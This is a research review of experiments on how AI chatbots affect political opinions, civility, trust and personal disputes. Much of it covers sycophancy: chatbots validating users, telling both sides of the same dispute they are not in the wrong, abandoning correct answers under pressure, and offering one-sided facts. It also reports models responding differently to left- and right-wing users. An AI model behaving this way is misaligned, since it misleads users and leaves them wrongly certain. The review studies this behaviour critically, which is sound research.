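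These differences need confirmation, because the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for the higher risk of chance findings. Also, about 17% of the participants who were supposed to argue against their own view did not.

Overall, people's feelings towards opponents improved more when they defended their own view than when they argued against it (d = 0.21). Earlier research on classroom debates had suggested the opposite. One difference is that people who defended their own view in this experiment heard the other side's arguments from a capable AI, whereas those who switched sides had to come up with those arguments themselves. Only about 15% of the advantage was statistically linked to changes in opinion, which again suggests that people can like their opponents more without being persuaded.

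The evidence that the AI was necessary is weaker. Another 58 participants wrote an essay instead of chatting. Among people who defended their own view, the AI chat improved feelings towards opponents more than the essay did (d = 0.33), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The same chats led to lower support for democratic norms than the essay did. However, 44% of participants started with the highest possible score on this measure, so scores had more room to fall than to rise. Still, warmer feelings towards opponents don't necessarily come with stronger support for democratic norms.

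Two weeks later, 350 participants returned to discuss a new topic. Those who had defended their own view no longer showed the improvement in feelings from the first session. They were now rating a different set of opponents, so the second session didn't test only how long the effect lasts. The result suggests that becoming warmer towards people who disagree about mail-in voting doesn't make someone warmer towards opponents in general.

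### Using AI to reword what people say to each other

An AI can help two political opponents talk to each other instead of acting as one of them. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested this by pairing Americans who disagreed about gun laws for online chats in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. In some pairs, GPT-3, an early large language model, suggested ways for one person to reword their messages.

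The suggestions restated the other person's point, made the message more polite, or validated the other person's view. Validation meant acknowledging that the view was legitimate, as in "I can see you care a lot about this issue," without saying that it was right. Users could send a suggestion, edit it, or keep their original message. Participants accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

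This is a useful test of tone because the suggestions changed little else. In a software analysis, the reworded messages contained more hedging, acknowledgement and positive emotion, while the mix of subjects stayed almost the same.

The people who received the reworded messages benefited most. If their partner had received at least one suggestion, they rated the conversation's quality about 4 percentage points higher, mostly meaning that they felt more respected and understood. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity," the willingness to respect opponents' views and try to understand them. This effect grew to about 6 points in conversations with at least four suggestions.

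The people who used the AI did not think the conversation was any better, perhaps because their partners had no AI help in being polite. But their democratic reciprocity seemed to increase by a similar amount. The suggestions had no detectable effect on anyone's opinion about gun policy.

The larger effect after four suggestions is less certain than the overall result, because people had to stay in the chat long enough to receive all four. Only 44% of the 1,574 participants were in chats that reached the intended length. Argyle and colleagues compared people who received suggestions with people in control chats of the same length and found no sign that the suggestions had affected who stayed.

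Nearly three months later, the researchers found no remaining effects. They think people would need repeated help to get a lasting benefit, though the experiment tested only a single chat. Help from an AI might also have less effect if people know about it and suspect their partner's courtesy isn't sincere.

### Did political discussion on Reddit become more civil after ChatGPT?

After ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, people could use it to write political comments outside any experiment. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for ChatGPT's effects in almost 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. To allow for seasonal changes, they compared the months before and after the release with the same months a year earlier.

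The researchers scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by comparing its wording with speeches in Congress. "Gun violence," for example, was more common among Democrats, and "illegal immigrants" among Republicans. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments moved about 0.003 points further left, and conservative users' comments moved about the same amount further right. Most comments score close to zero, so the researchers estimate that even this small shift would move a typical liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% for its side.

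Comments also became slightly more civil. On scales from 0 to 1, the average toxicity score fell by about 0.002 and the average hostility score by about 0.004. The toxicity score estimates what share of human raters would find a comment toxic, and the hostility score measures how close its language is to the word "hate." The researchers found no notable change in anger, fear, surprise or sadness.

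The two changes occurred mainly among different users. Slant shifted mostly among people who seldom commented, whose writing also showed the most signs of AI use, such as greater length and more predictable wording. Hostility fell most clearly among frequent commenters, who showed fewer of these signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted comments made the forum politer and that other users adapted to this. This would be a form of mirroring, though they did not observe anyone changing their tone in response to a particular AI-assisted comment.

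They attribute the shift in slant to AI-assisted replies tending to move towards the position of the post they answered. Most political discussion online is between people who already agree, so these replies would reinforce shared views more often than soften disagreements.

The study may not identify AI-assisted comments reliably. The researchers used an older detection program that gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human-written, even though about three-quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT's release. They counted the 30% of comments rated least likely to be human-written as AI-assisted. Many of these were probably short or ordinary comments written by people. Wang and colleagues expect such errors to average out over millions of comments, but they would not if the program misclassified some kinds of comments more often than others.

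The midterm elections also complicate the comparison, because the United States held them three weeks before ChatGPT's release and held none in the comparison year. Political talk may become less hostile once a campaign is over. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released three weeks earlier, they found no similar shift in slant, which makes the elections a less likely explanation for that result.

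Even if ChatGPT caused both changes, they were changes in what people posted. Wang and colleagues point out that people can post more partisan comments without becoming more extreme, and politer ones without becoming less hostile. Someone who uses an AI to remove the insults from a comment may dislike the other side as much as before.

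## Does an AI that agrees and validates make people's views more extreme?

A chatbot instructed to agree with people can make their political views slightly more extreme, mainly because it gives them only facts that support their side. Praise and sympathy make the chat more enjoyable, but researchers have found little evidence that they change opinions by themselves. Ordinary assistants also agree with users a lot, but in experiments they have mostly not pushed users' opinions or decisions further in the direction users already leaned.

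### Agreement on guns, abortion, immigration and healthcare

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average."* In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, then had a short discussion with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version was instructed to validate and affirm the person's view, and the disagreeable version was instructed to question that view and open the person up to others. A third version had no special instructions, and a control version talked about owning dogs and cats.

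The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04, and that a disagreeable one made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points compared with a control chat. Rathje and colleagues report that the disagreeable chatbot also lowered certainty. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) are more cautious in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, writing that these chatbots only "sometimes" shift attitudes.

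GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

A much smaller study also suggests that disagreement changes more minds than agreement. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always disagreed, compared with 33% after one that reinforced their view and 31% after a balanced one. The study had only 83 participants, and the difference between the disagreeing and reinforcing chatbots was not statistically significant.

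### One-sided facts or validation?

A sycophantic chatbot differs from a disagreeable one in its stance, its evidence and usually its tone. Rathje and colleagues tested which part of sycophancy matters in their third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with 1,183 people. They made two versions of both the sycophantic and the disagreeable chatbots, one that gave facts and one that did not.

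Suppose a user wants stricter gun laws. The sycophantic chatbot with facts could list evidence that these laws save lives and leave out any evidence against them. The one without facts could only call the user's view sensible and well thought out.

When the chatbots gave facts, the sycophantic one left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one did. Iyer reports no difference between the chatbots that gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the chat. That conclusion fits the experiments on conspiracy theories and political persuasion, in which chatbots that could not use facts changed beliefs much less.

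However, a difference between the effects of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots could arise because the first made people more extreme or because the second made them more moderate. Some of the effect of facts could therefore come from the disagreeing chatbot's counterevidence. If the groups were equal in size, each also had only about 240 people, so the study could have missed a small effect of validation without facts.

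*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on attitudes toward ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Participants got search results biased for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The biased information strongly affected their attitudes. The sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own, so flattery may have some influence on people's views of a policy they know little about. People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both.

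### Agreement in personal conflicts

The best evidence on whether wording matters comes from research on personal disputes, not politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans on quarrels with relatives, friends and partners.

The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. Most of the models' replies to general requests for advice took no clear position. Among those that did, an average of about 87% per model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, compared with 39% for human advisers. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum in which the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

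In the experiments, the AI either approved or disapproved of what each participant had done. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior. The table shows how much the ratings differed when the AI approved rather than disapproved.

| Experiment | Participants | Situation | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
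|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral reply | 2.04 higher | 1.45 lower |
| 2b | 801 | Imagined dispute, reply labeled as AI or human | 1.53 higher | 1.03 lower |
| 3 | 800 | Live chat about a real dispute from the person's past | 1.04 higher | 0.49 lower |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, where people knew the whole story and may already have made up their minds. An approving AI reply also made participants less likely to apologize or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute (50%, compared with 75% after a disapproving reply).

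None of the three experiments included a neutral AI, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from approval making people self-righteous and how much from disapproval making them sorry. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked with a sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than people who had talked with the neutral one. Blaming the other person is not the same as feeling in the right, but this suggests that disapproval produced some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

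### Does it matter how warmly the AI says it?

In experiment 2a, Cheng and colleagues varied the AI's verdict and its wording independently. In one of the four disputes, a man told his parents about his wife's pregnancy during Christmas at his brother's home, three weeks after his brother's wife had miscarried. She found out and cried for the rest of the day.

GPT-4o's original reply sided with the man. The researchers had the model write a disapproving reply that followed a human critic's arguments, then rewrite both replies in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend. The table shows phrases from these four replies, which appear in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). It also shows the estimated effect of the warmer wording across all four disputes.

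| Verdict | Neutral wording | Warm wording | Effect of warmth on belief in being right | Effect of warmth on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproving | "This demonstrates a lack of consideration." | "I know you'll handle things better next time." | 0.15 higher | 0.12 higher |
| Approving | "You're not in the wrong." | "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong." | 0.08 higher | 0.09 lower |

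(The estimates for the approving replies come from adding two regression coefficients.)

Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect of wording on either outcome. In the same analysis, the estimated effect of approval on people's belief that they were right was 2.07 points. Among people who read a disapproving reply, the experiment could have missed an increase in that belief of up to about half a point from warmer wording, but not a much larger one. The researchers conclude that changing an AI's style is unlikely to prevent the harm from sycophancy.

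The approving replies are a weak test of this because even the "neutral" one was kind. It called the man thoughtful and said he should not feel guilty. The disapproving replies differed much more in tone. The neutral one called his actions "poorly thought out," while the warm one said the announcement might have seemed "a bit insensitive" and ended with a heart emoji. Yet people who read the warm criticism were no less willing to make amends than those who read the neutral version.

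The live chat results support the same conclusion. Both chatbots had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, and to acknowledge the user's feelings where appropriate. They differed only in whether they treated the user's actions as justified, and this difference shifted users' belief that they were in the right by a full point.

One possible reason is that the approving AI was less likely to mention the other person or how that person might see the dispute. This resembles the one-sided facts in Rathje and colleagues' experiment, since the other person's point of view is often the most important evidence against one's own in a quarrel.

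### How true examples can make someone wrongly certain

Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that selected evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational person. They use Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for updating a belief given new evidence.

Suppose a user wonders how well a job-training program works. If the program is very effective, 80% of studies should find a benefit. If it makes little difference, only half should. The user thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, but tells the AI about the hopeful one. In reality, half of all studies find a benefit.

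A study that finds a benefit is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely if the program is very effective as if it isn't. A study that finds no benefit is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 times as likely. The user started with even odds, so multiplying these numbers gives the new odds that the program is very effective.

| Ten studies the user sees | Odds | Belief that the program is very effective |
|---|---|---|
| A fair sample: 5 find a benefit, 5 do not | 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵ = 0.11 | 10% |
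| A sample that fits the user's idea: 8 find a benefit, 2 do not | 1.6⁸ × 0.4² = 6.9 | 87% |
| Only favorable studies: 10 find a benefit | 1.6¹⁰ = 110 | 99% |

All the studies are real and the user's arithmetic is correct. Their only mistake is assuming that the AI picked the studies without regard to what they had told it.

An AI that picks evidence this way doesn't help users find the truth. If a user had suggested that the program makes little difference, the AI would have shown them five studies of each kind, and they would have become more certain too. Batista and Griffiths prove that if people suggest each idea in proportion to how likely they think it is, the group's average belief stays exactly where it started, so the group learns nothing even though each person feels better informed. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model in which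 the AI's approval leads an ideally rational user to propose a bolder version of the idea, which the AI then approves as well.

To test their account, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sequences of three numbers with the help of GPT-5.1. Everyone started with 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The AI then showed them two more sequences, and they gave a new guess and confidence rating after each. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but 2-4-6 also fits narrower rules such as "increases by two."

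| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% | 9.5 higher |
| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | 5.4 higher |
| To contradict the person's guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% | 20.6 lower |
| Even numbers at random | 29.5% | 56.8 lower |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used ordinary GPT-5.1. Using GPT-5.1 made people more confident but rarely led them to the rule. All the sequences the researchers asked for followed the true rule, so people could become overconfident without seeing any false examples.

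Another group talked to a chatbot that was instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but not instructed on which sequences to show. In this group, 11.8% found the rule. Praise did not make people less likely to find it than they were with the ordinary model, though the comparison is rough because each group had only about 100 people.

The results only partly support the theory. People whose guesses were contradicted found the rule more often than people whose guesses were confirmed (14.1% compared with 8.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Batista and Griffiths also describe the ordinary model as equivalent to the confirming one, but they counted any difference in discovery rates below 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is a wide margin when both rates are below 10%. People also have no personal stake in a number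 puzzle, and they may treat evidence about their political beliefs differently.

### Do people allow for the AI's bias?

The Bayesian argument holds only if the user doesn't know that the AI is selective. If a user expects the AI to show eight favorable studies out of ten whatever the truth is, the user learns nothing about the program from seeing eight.

Conlon and Schwardmann found signs that people do allow for this. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then either had no chat, chatted with an ordinary AI model or chatted with a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

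The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would drive people further apart.

The more sycophantic version brought people's choices closer together less than the ordinary one did, and had no significant effect compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn from the AI's information and discount its usual level of flattery, so only an unusual amount misleads them. People's choices also converged more when the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more objective facts. The researchers found no evidence that flattery made critical information easier to accept.

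Political arguments could be different, because most of the 30 decisions had little to do with people's political identity. AI models may also be more one-sided on politics. *AI Pandering* describes a test of ChatGPT and Grok in which other language models played users who had various political leanings but did not state them outright. In conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view 60–90% of the time, and pandered most to users with extreme views. Because the users were simulated, the test cannot show whether such conversations would make real people more extreme.

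Experiments with real people so far suggest that a single chat has a small effect. In Rathje and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly change how extreme people's views were. Walter's validating chatbot rarely made people's opinions on Ukraine more extreme.

### Acknowledging a feeling without endorsing a claim

A few words can separate acknowledging a user's feeling from endorsing a claim, as in these possible replies to someone who is upset because "there are basically no limits on who can buy a gun."

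| Reply | The feeling | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| "It sounds as if this really worries you." | Acknowledged | Left open |
| "It's understandable to worry about who can buy a gun." | Called understandable | Left open |
| "It's understandable to worry when anyone can buy a gun." | Called understandable | Endorsed indirectly |
| "You're right, there are no limits at all." | Not mentioned | Endorsed openly |

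The third reply is the easiest to get wrong. It sounds like sympathy, but it treats a false claim as a fact.

Acknowledging feelings can be useful in itself. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* describes an experiment by Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih with more than 1,200 people. Participants wrote about a work incident that had angered them, rated their anger from 1 to 7 and discussed it with a chatbot. Some chatbots began by validating the person's emotions. Some participants knew the chatbot was an AI, while others thought it was a human expert named Emily Carter.

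| Supposed partner | Fall in anger with emotional validation (points) | Fall in anger without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.18 | 0.92 |
| Human expert | 1.49 | 1.24 |

Anger fell in every group, though some of it might have faded without any chat. Starting the conversation with emotional validation reduced anger by about an extra quarter of a point, whether or not people knew they were talking to an AI. Those who knew also thought the conversation had helped them more when it started with validation (3.8 compared with 3.45 on a seven-point scale).

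The experiment measured anger, not opinions, so it doesn't show whether the people the chatbot validated became more certain that a boss or colleague had wronged them. That is a fair question because the chatbot said it could see why the incident was "so troubling," which comes close to agreeing that something bad had happened.

Experiments in which an AI acknowledged feelings but still disagreed are more reassuring. Cheng and colleagues found that people who talked to an empathic but disapproving chatbot felt less in the right than those whose chatbot approved. Hruschka and Appel found that a chatbot that listened receptively made political opinions as moderate as an unreceptive one did.

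### Three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI

An AI's agreement might affect people who regularly confide in it in ways that a single chat would not reveal. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants given an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do harm.

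People who talked with the sycophantic AI were no more certain of their views than those who talked with the neutral one, but they were more certain than those who talked with the challenging one. Certainty did not build up over the three weeks. The sycophantic AI had no detectable effect on intellectual humility compared with the neutral one (d = 0.01), and no significant effect on how people rated themselves compared with the average person. This differs from what Rathje and colleagues found after a single political chat.

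The sycophantic AI left its users less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral AI's users were (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They felt increasingly understood by the AI and came closer to preferring it to friends and family as a source of personal advice, but they spent no less time with other people.

The study was meant to isolate the effect of agreement, so all three versions of the AI had the same instructions on tone. However, the researchers also used a second step to remove validating or affirming language from the neutral AI's replies. This may have removed some warmth along with the agreement, which matters most for the results about feeling understood.

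In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say their chosen AI had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

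## Do people trust a warm AI more, and is it less accurate?

Warmth can make people trust an AI more in some situations, but it is often hard to separate from agreement with the user. Training models to sound warm in every reply has made several of them less accurate. Warmth does not have to reduce accuracy, though, because newer models can become much less sycophantic without becoming cold if their system prompt asks for both honesty and kindness.

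### Warmth, agreement and trust

When people discuss politics with an AI, they tend to trust it less if it challenges them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) had 200 people in the United States discuss social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no special instructions. The objective version had to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The mildly sycophantic version had to be supportive and criticize only gently, and the strongly sycophantic version had to agree even when that made it less accurate.

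The researchers also tested the four versions without human participants. Some tests used factual questions, and another presented the same personal dispute from each side in turn.

| Version | Correct on general knowledge | Correct after a user kept pushing a wrong answer | Sided with both people in the same dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| Baseline | 54% | 60% | 25% |
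| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 63% |

(The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions.)

All four versions had about the same level of knowledge, but the objective one was much better at sticking to a correct answer. Yet participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the baseline (3.73 compared with 4.26 on a five-point scale). The sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline already agreed with users a lot.

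The policy discussions did not test accuracy, so this doesn't mean people knowingly preferred wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the AI expressed it. The objective version may have had one benefit. People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of its discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. That difference is less certain once the analysis allows for the number of outcomes tested.

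*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* also found that disagreement lowered trust. The average trust rating was 4.56 for a chatbot that always opposed the user, 5.17 for one that reinforced their view and 5.49 for a balanced one. Giving in to a user can lower trust too. One participant called the opposing chatbot unreliable because it switched to their side after a single question.

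Trust also depends on which side the AI claims to represent. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, people trusted AI most after talking with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. They trusted AI less when their own party's chatbot disagreed or the other party's chatbot agreed. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

### Empathy outside politics

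The clearest test of empathetic wording comes from a study of legal advice. In *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI*, Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues (2024) asked 277 people in Chicago to imagine a dispute with a landlord over a deposit. Each got advice from an empathetic chatbot, a neutral chatbot or a page of frequently asked questions. Both chatbots used the same legal reasoning, but the empathetic one said "your deposit" instead of "the deposit," thanked people for their answers and told them it cared about them.

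Half the participants read a version of the story written to make them angry, with an unresponsive landlord and no heating in winter. The table shows average trust scores, which appear to be the sum of four seven-point ratings.

| Source of advice | Calm participants | Angry participants |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic chatbot | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| Neutral chatbot | 15.6 | 15.7 |
| Page of questions and answers | 16.3 | 16.8 |

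The chatbot's empathy raised trust by two points among calm people but not among angry ones, although Brunswicker and colleagues had expected anger to strengthen the effect. Angry people may want their problem fixed and find caring phrases from a machine insincere. The result needs confirmation because the paper is inconsistent about which groups used which chatbot and which read the upsetting story.

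Other research is also mixed. According to the literature review in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an AI's warmth influences trust more than its competence does, and can nudge people to accept its answers when they are unsure. But in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, only seven of about 200 participants mentioned warmth in their comments. Four of the seven saw it as a negative, including one who complained that the chatbot was often wrong despite being so cheerful. People may not notice how much tone affects them, so these comments don't rule out an effect.

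An AI can also lose trust by being too familiar. *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of AI companions, found that people trusted the AI less when it made claims about its relationship with the user, as well as when it invalidated the user.

### How agreement can pass for neutrality

People tend to judge an AI's neutrality relative to their own views. An AI that supports what they consider common sense may not seem to be taking a side, which could explain why participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

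Users also see only their own conversation. When Naveed and Fain presented each side of a dispute separately, the baseline version told both people they were not in the wrong in a quarter of cases. Each person would have seen what looked like an independent verdict in their favor, and could have discovered the problem only by comparing replies with the other person.

A neutral tone can make a chatbot's agreement with a user more convincing. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or kept a balanced view. Its tone was either neutral or full of praise, with phrases such as "what a thoughtful perspective."

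Agreeing with users made the chatbot seem more authentic and trustworthy when its tone was neutral, but had the opposite effect when it also praised them. Sun and Wang suggest that one friendly signal seems natural, while several at once make people suspect that the AI is trying to win them over. If so, a sycophantic assistant that stops flattering users but still agrees with them could be harder to spot. The experiment covered only one topic, though, and people may react differently on issues tied to their political identity.

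### What happens when people think an AI is biased?

Suspicion of political bias makes an AI less persuasive, even if its instructions stay the same. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether rent control works or tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation, using only truthful arguments.

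Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the other party. A stronger version of this warning added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%.

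People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests they were defending their side against an opponent rather than losing interest in the conversation. The warning also slightly reduced their general trust in AI chatbots (d = −0.10). Its effect on persuasion did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

Even so, the AI kept almost three-quarters of its influence. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) found that an AI with a real political slant can also remain persuasive. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted political news headlines, checked them with a chatbot and rated them again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web, but one used only left-leaning news sources and the other only right-leaning ones. Each was also instructed in its system prompt to express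 the matching political outlook.

Both chatbots generally raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even among people with opposing politics. Political distance mattered only when both the chatbot and a true headline were far from the participant's own politics, in which case trust in the headline rose less. The chatbot's politics made no difference for false headlines.

Wrong and inconclusive verdicts also changed people's trust in the news. A user can therefore start out right about a headline and become less accurate after checking it. The chatbots' slant did little to limit their influence, perhaps partly because nobody warned participants about it directly. They saw lists of typical news sources and color-coded citations, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read an explicit warning. People may also defend an opinion about the economy more strongly than their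 first impression of a headline.

### Do models treat left-wing and right-wing users differently?

Some suspicion of bias is reasonable, because models do not respond equally to users with different politics. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran almost 150,000 simulated debates with four models from the Qwen and Llama families and measured how often a model accepted or built on a user's argument.

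In one part of the study, the researchers separated the user's politics from the position the user defended. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it would burden workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it because it would give the state too much power. After five rounds, the models accepted 68% of arguments for progressive positions and 27% of arguments for conservative ones. When users defended the same position, the models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's.

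Models were also 9 points less likely to accept arguments from users who seemed poorly informed than from users who seemed to be experts. Whether users argued with emotion, facts or questions made much less difference.

The pattern also appeared when the researchers used arguments from 5,376 real debates on Debate.org, but the gap between left and right was smaller (7.6 points). The models may have responded to the reasons users gave rather than to their identity, since left-wing and right-wing users defended the same position with different arguments.

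Elbouanani and colleagues also showed that training can change this gap. They further trained one copy of a model on Wikipedia articles and another on articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with more right-leaning political content. The left-wing advantage was 13.1 points in the copy trained on Wikipedia but disappeared in the one trained on Grokipedia.

### Training a model to be warm

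*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether a change in tone alone can make a model less accurate. It is the published version of the 2025 preprint on warm and empathetic models.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in warmer language while keeping their meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five existing models, training each one further on this small set of warm replies. The models were Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

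Error rates rose on all four tests of factual accuracy.

| Subject of the questions | Average rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

After accounting for differences between models and tests, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on questions with no added personal details. The study's abstract gives a larger rise, of 10 to 30 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study uses the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response."

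The accuracy gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the question. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

Warm models were also more sycophantic. When a question included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models. When the question also included an emotional statement, the gap was 12.1 points.

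To check whether any fine-tuning would raise error rates in the same way, the researchers trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional. Error rates stayed about the same or fell, with changes from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm replies were shorter than the originals on average, but adjusting for length barely reduced the effect of warmth on errors.

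The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests, and refused harmful requests about as often. However, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models easier to manipulate into producing harmful material.

### Is warmth to blame, or the training?

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues directly challenged this conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the models lost accuracy because the training conversations were unlike the test questions. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three small models on either the original replies or warm versions of them.

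| Test | Fall in accuracy after training on original replies (points) | Fall in accuracy after training on warm replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | 7 | 6 |
| Trivia | 7 | 7 |
| Medical knowledge | 5 | 5 |

(These are averages calculated from the results for the three models.)

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. This seems to contradict the cold-training results, but the two studies differ in several ways. Shi and colleagues used models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Ibrahim and colleagues cold-trained only much larger ones. Small models may lose existing knowledge more easily during fine-tuning. The cold replies, unlike the original ones, had also been rewritten to be direct, which could itself help a model stay accurate.

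The format of the tests may matter too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about falsehoods and medicine, which leave little room for a warm model to soften its answer, while Ibrahim and colleagues let models answer in their own words. Both studies also used open-ended trivia questions, on which warm training reduced accuracy by 4 points more than ordinary training in two of the three small models, but by 9 points less in the third.

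Shi and colleagues' second experiment suggests that warmth itself can still do some harm. They trained three models on warm answers to a smaller set of questions, similar to those in the tests. The models lost little or no factual accuracy, but all three scored 9 to 23 points lower on honesty under pressure, which measures whether a model contradicts what it otherwise gives as true when a prompt pushes it to.

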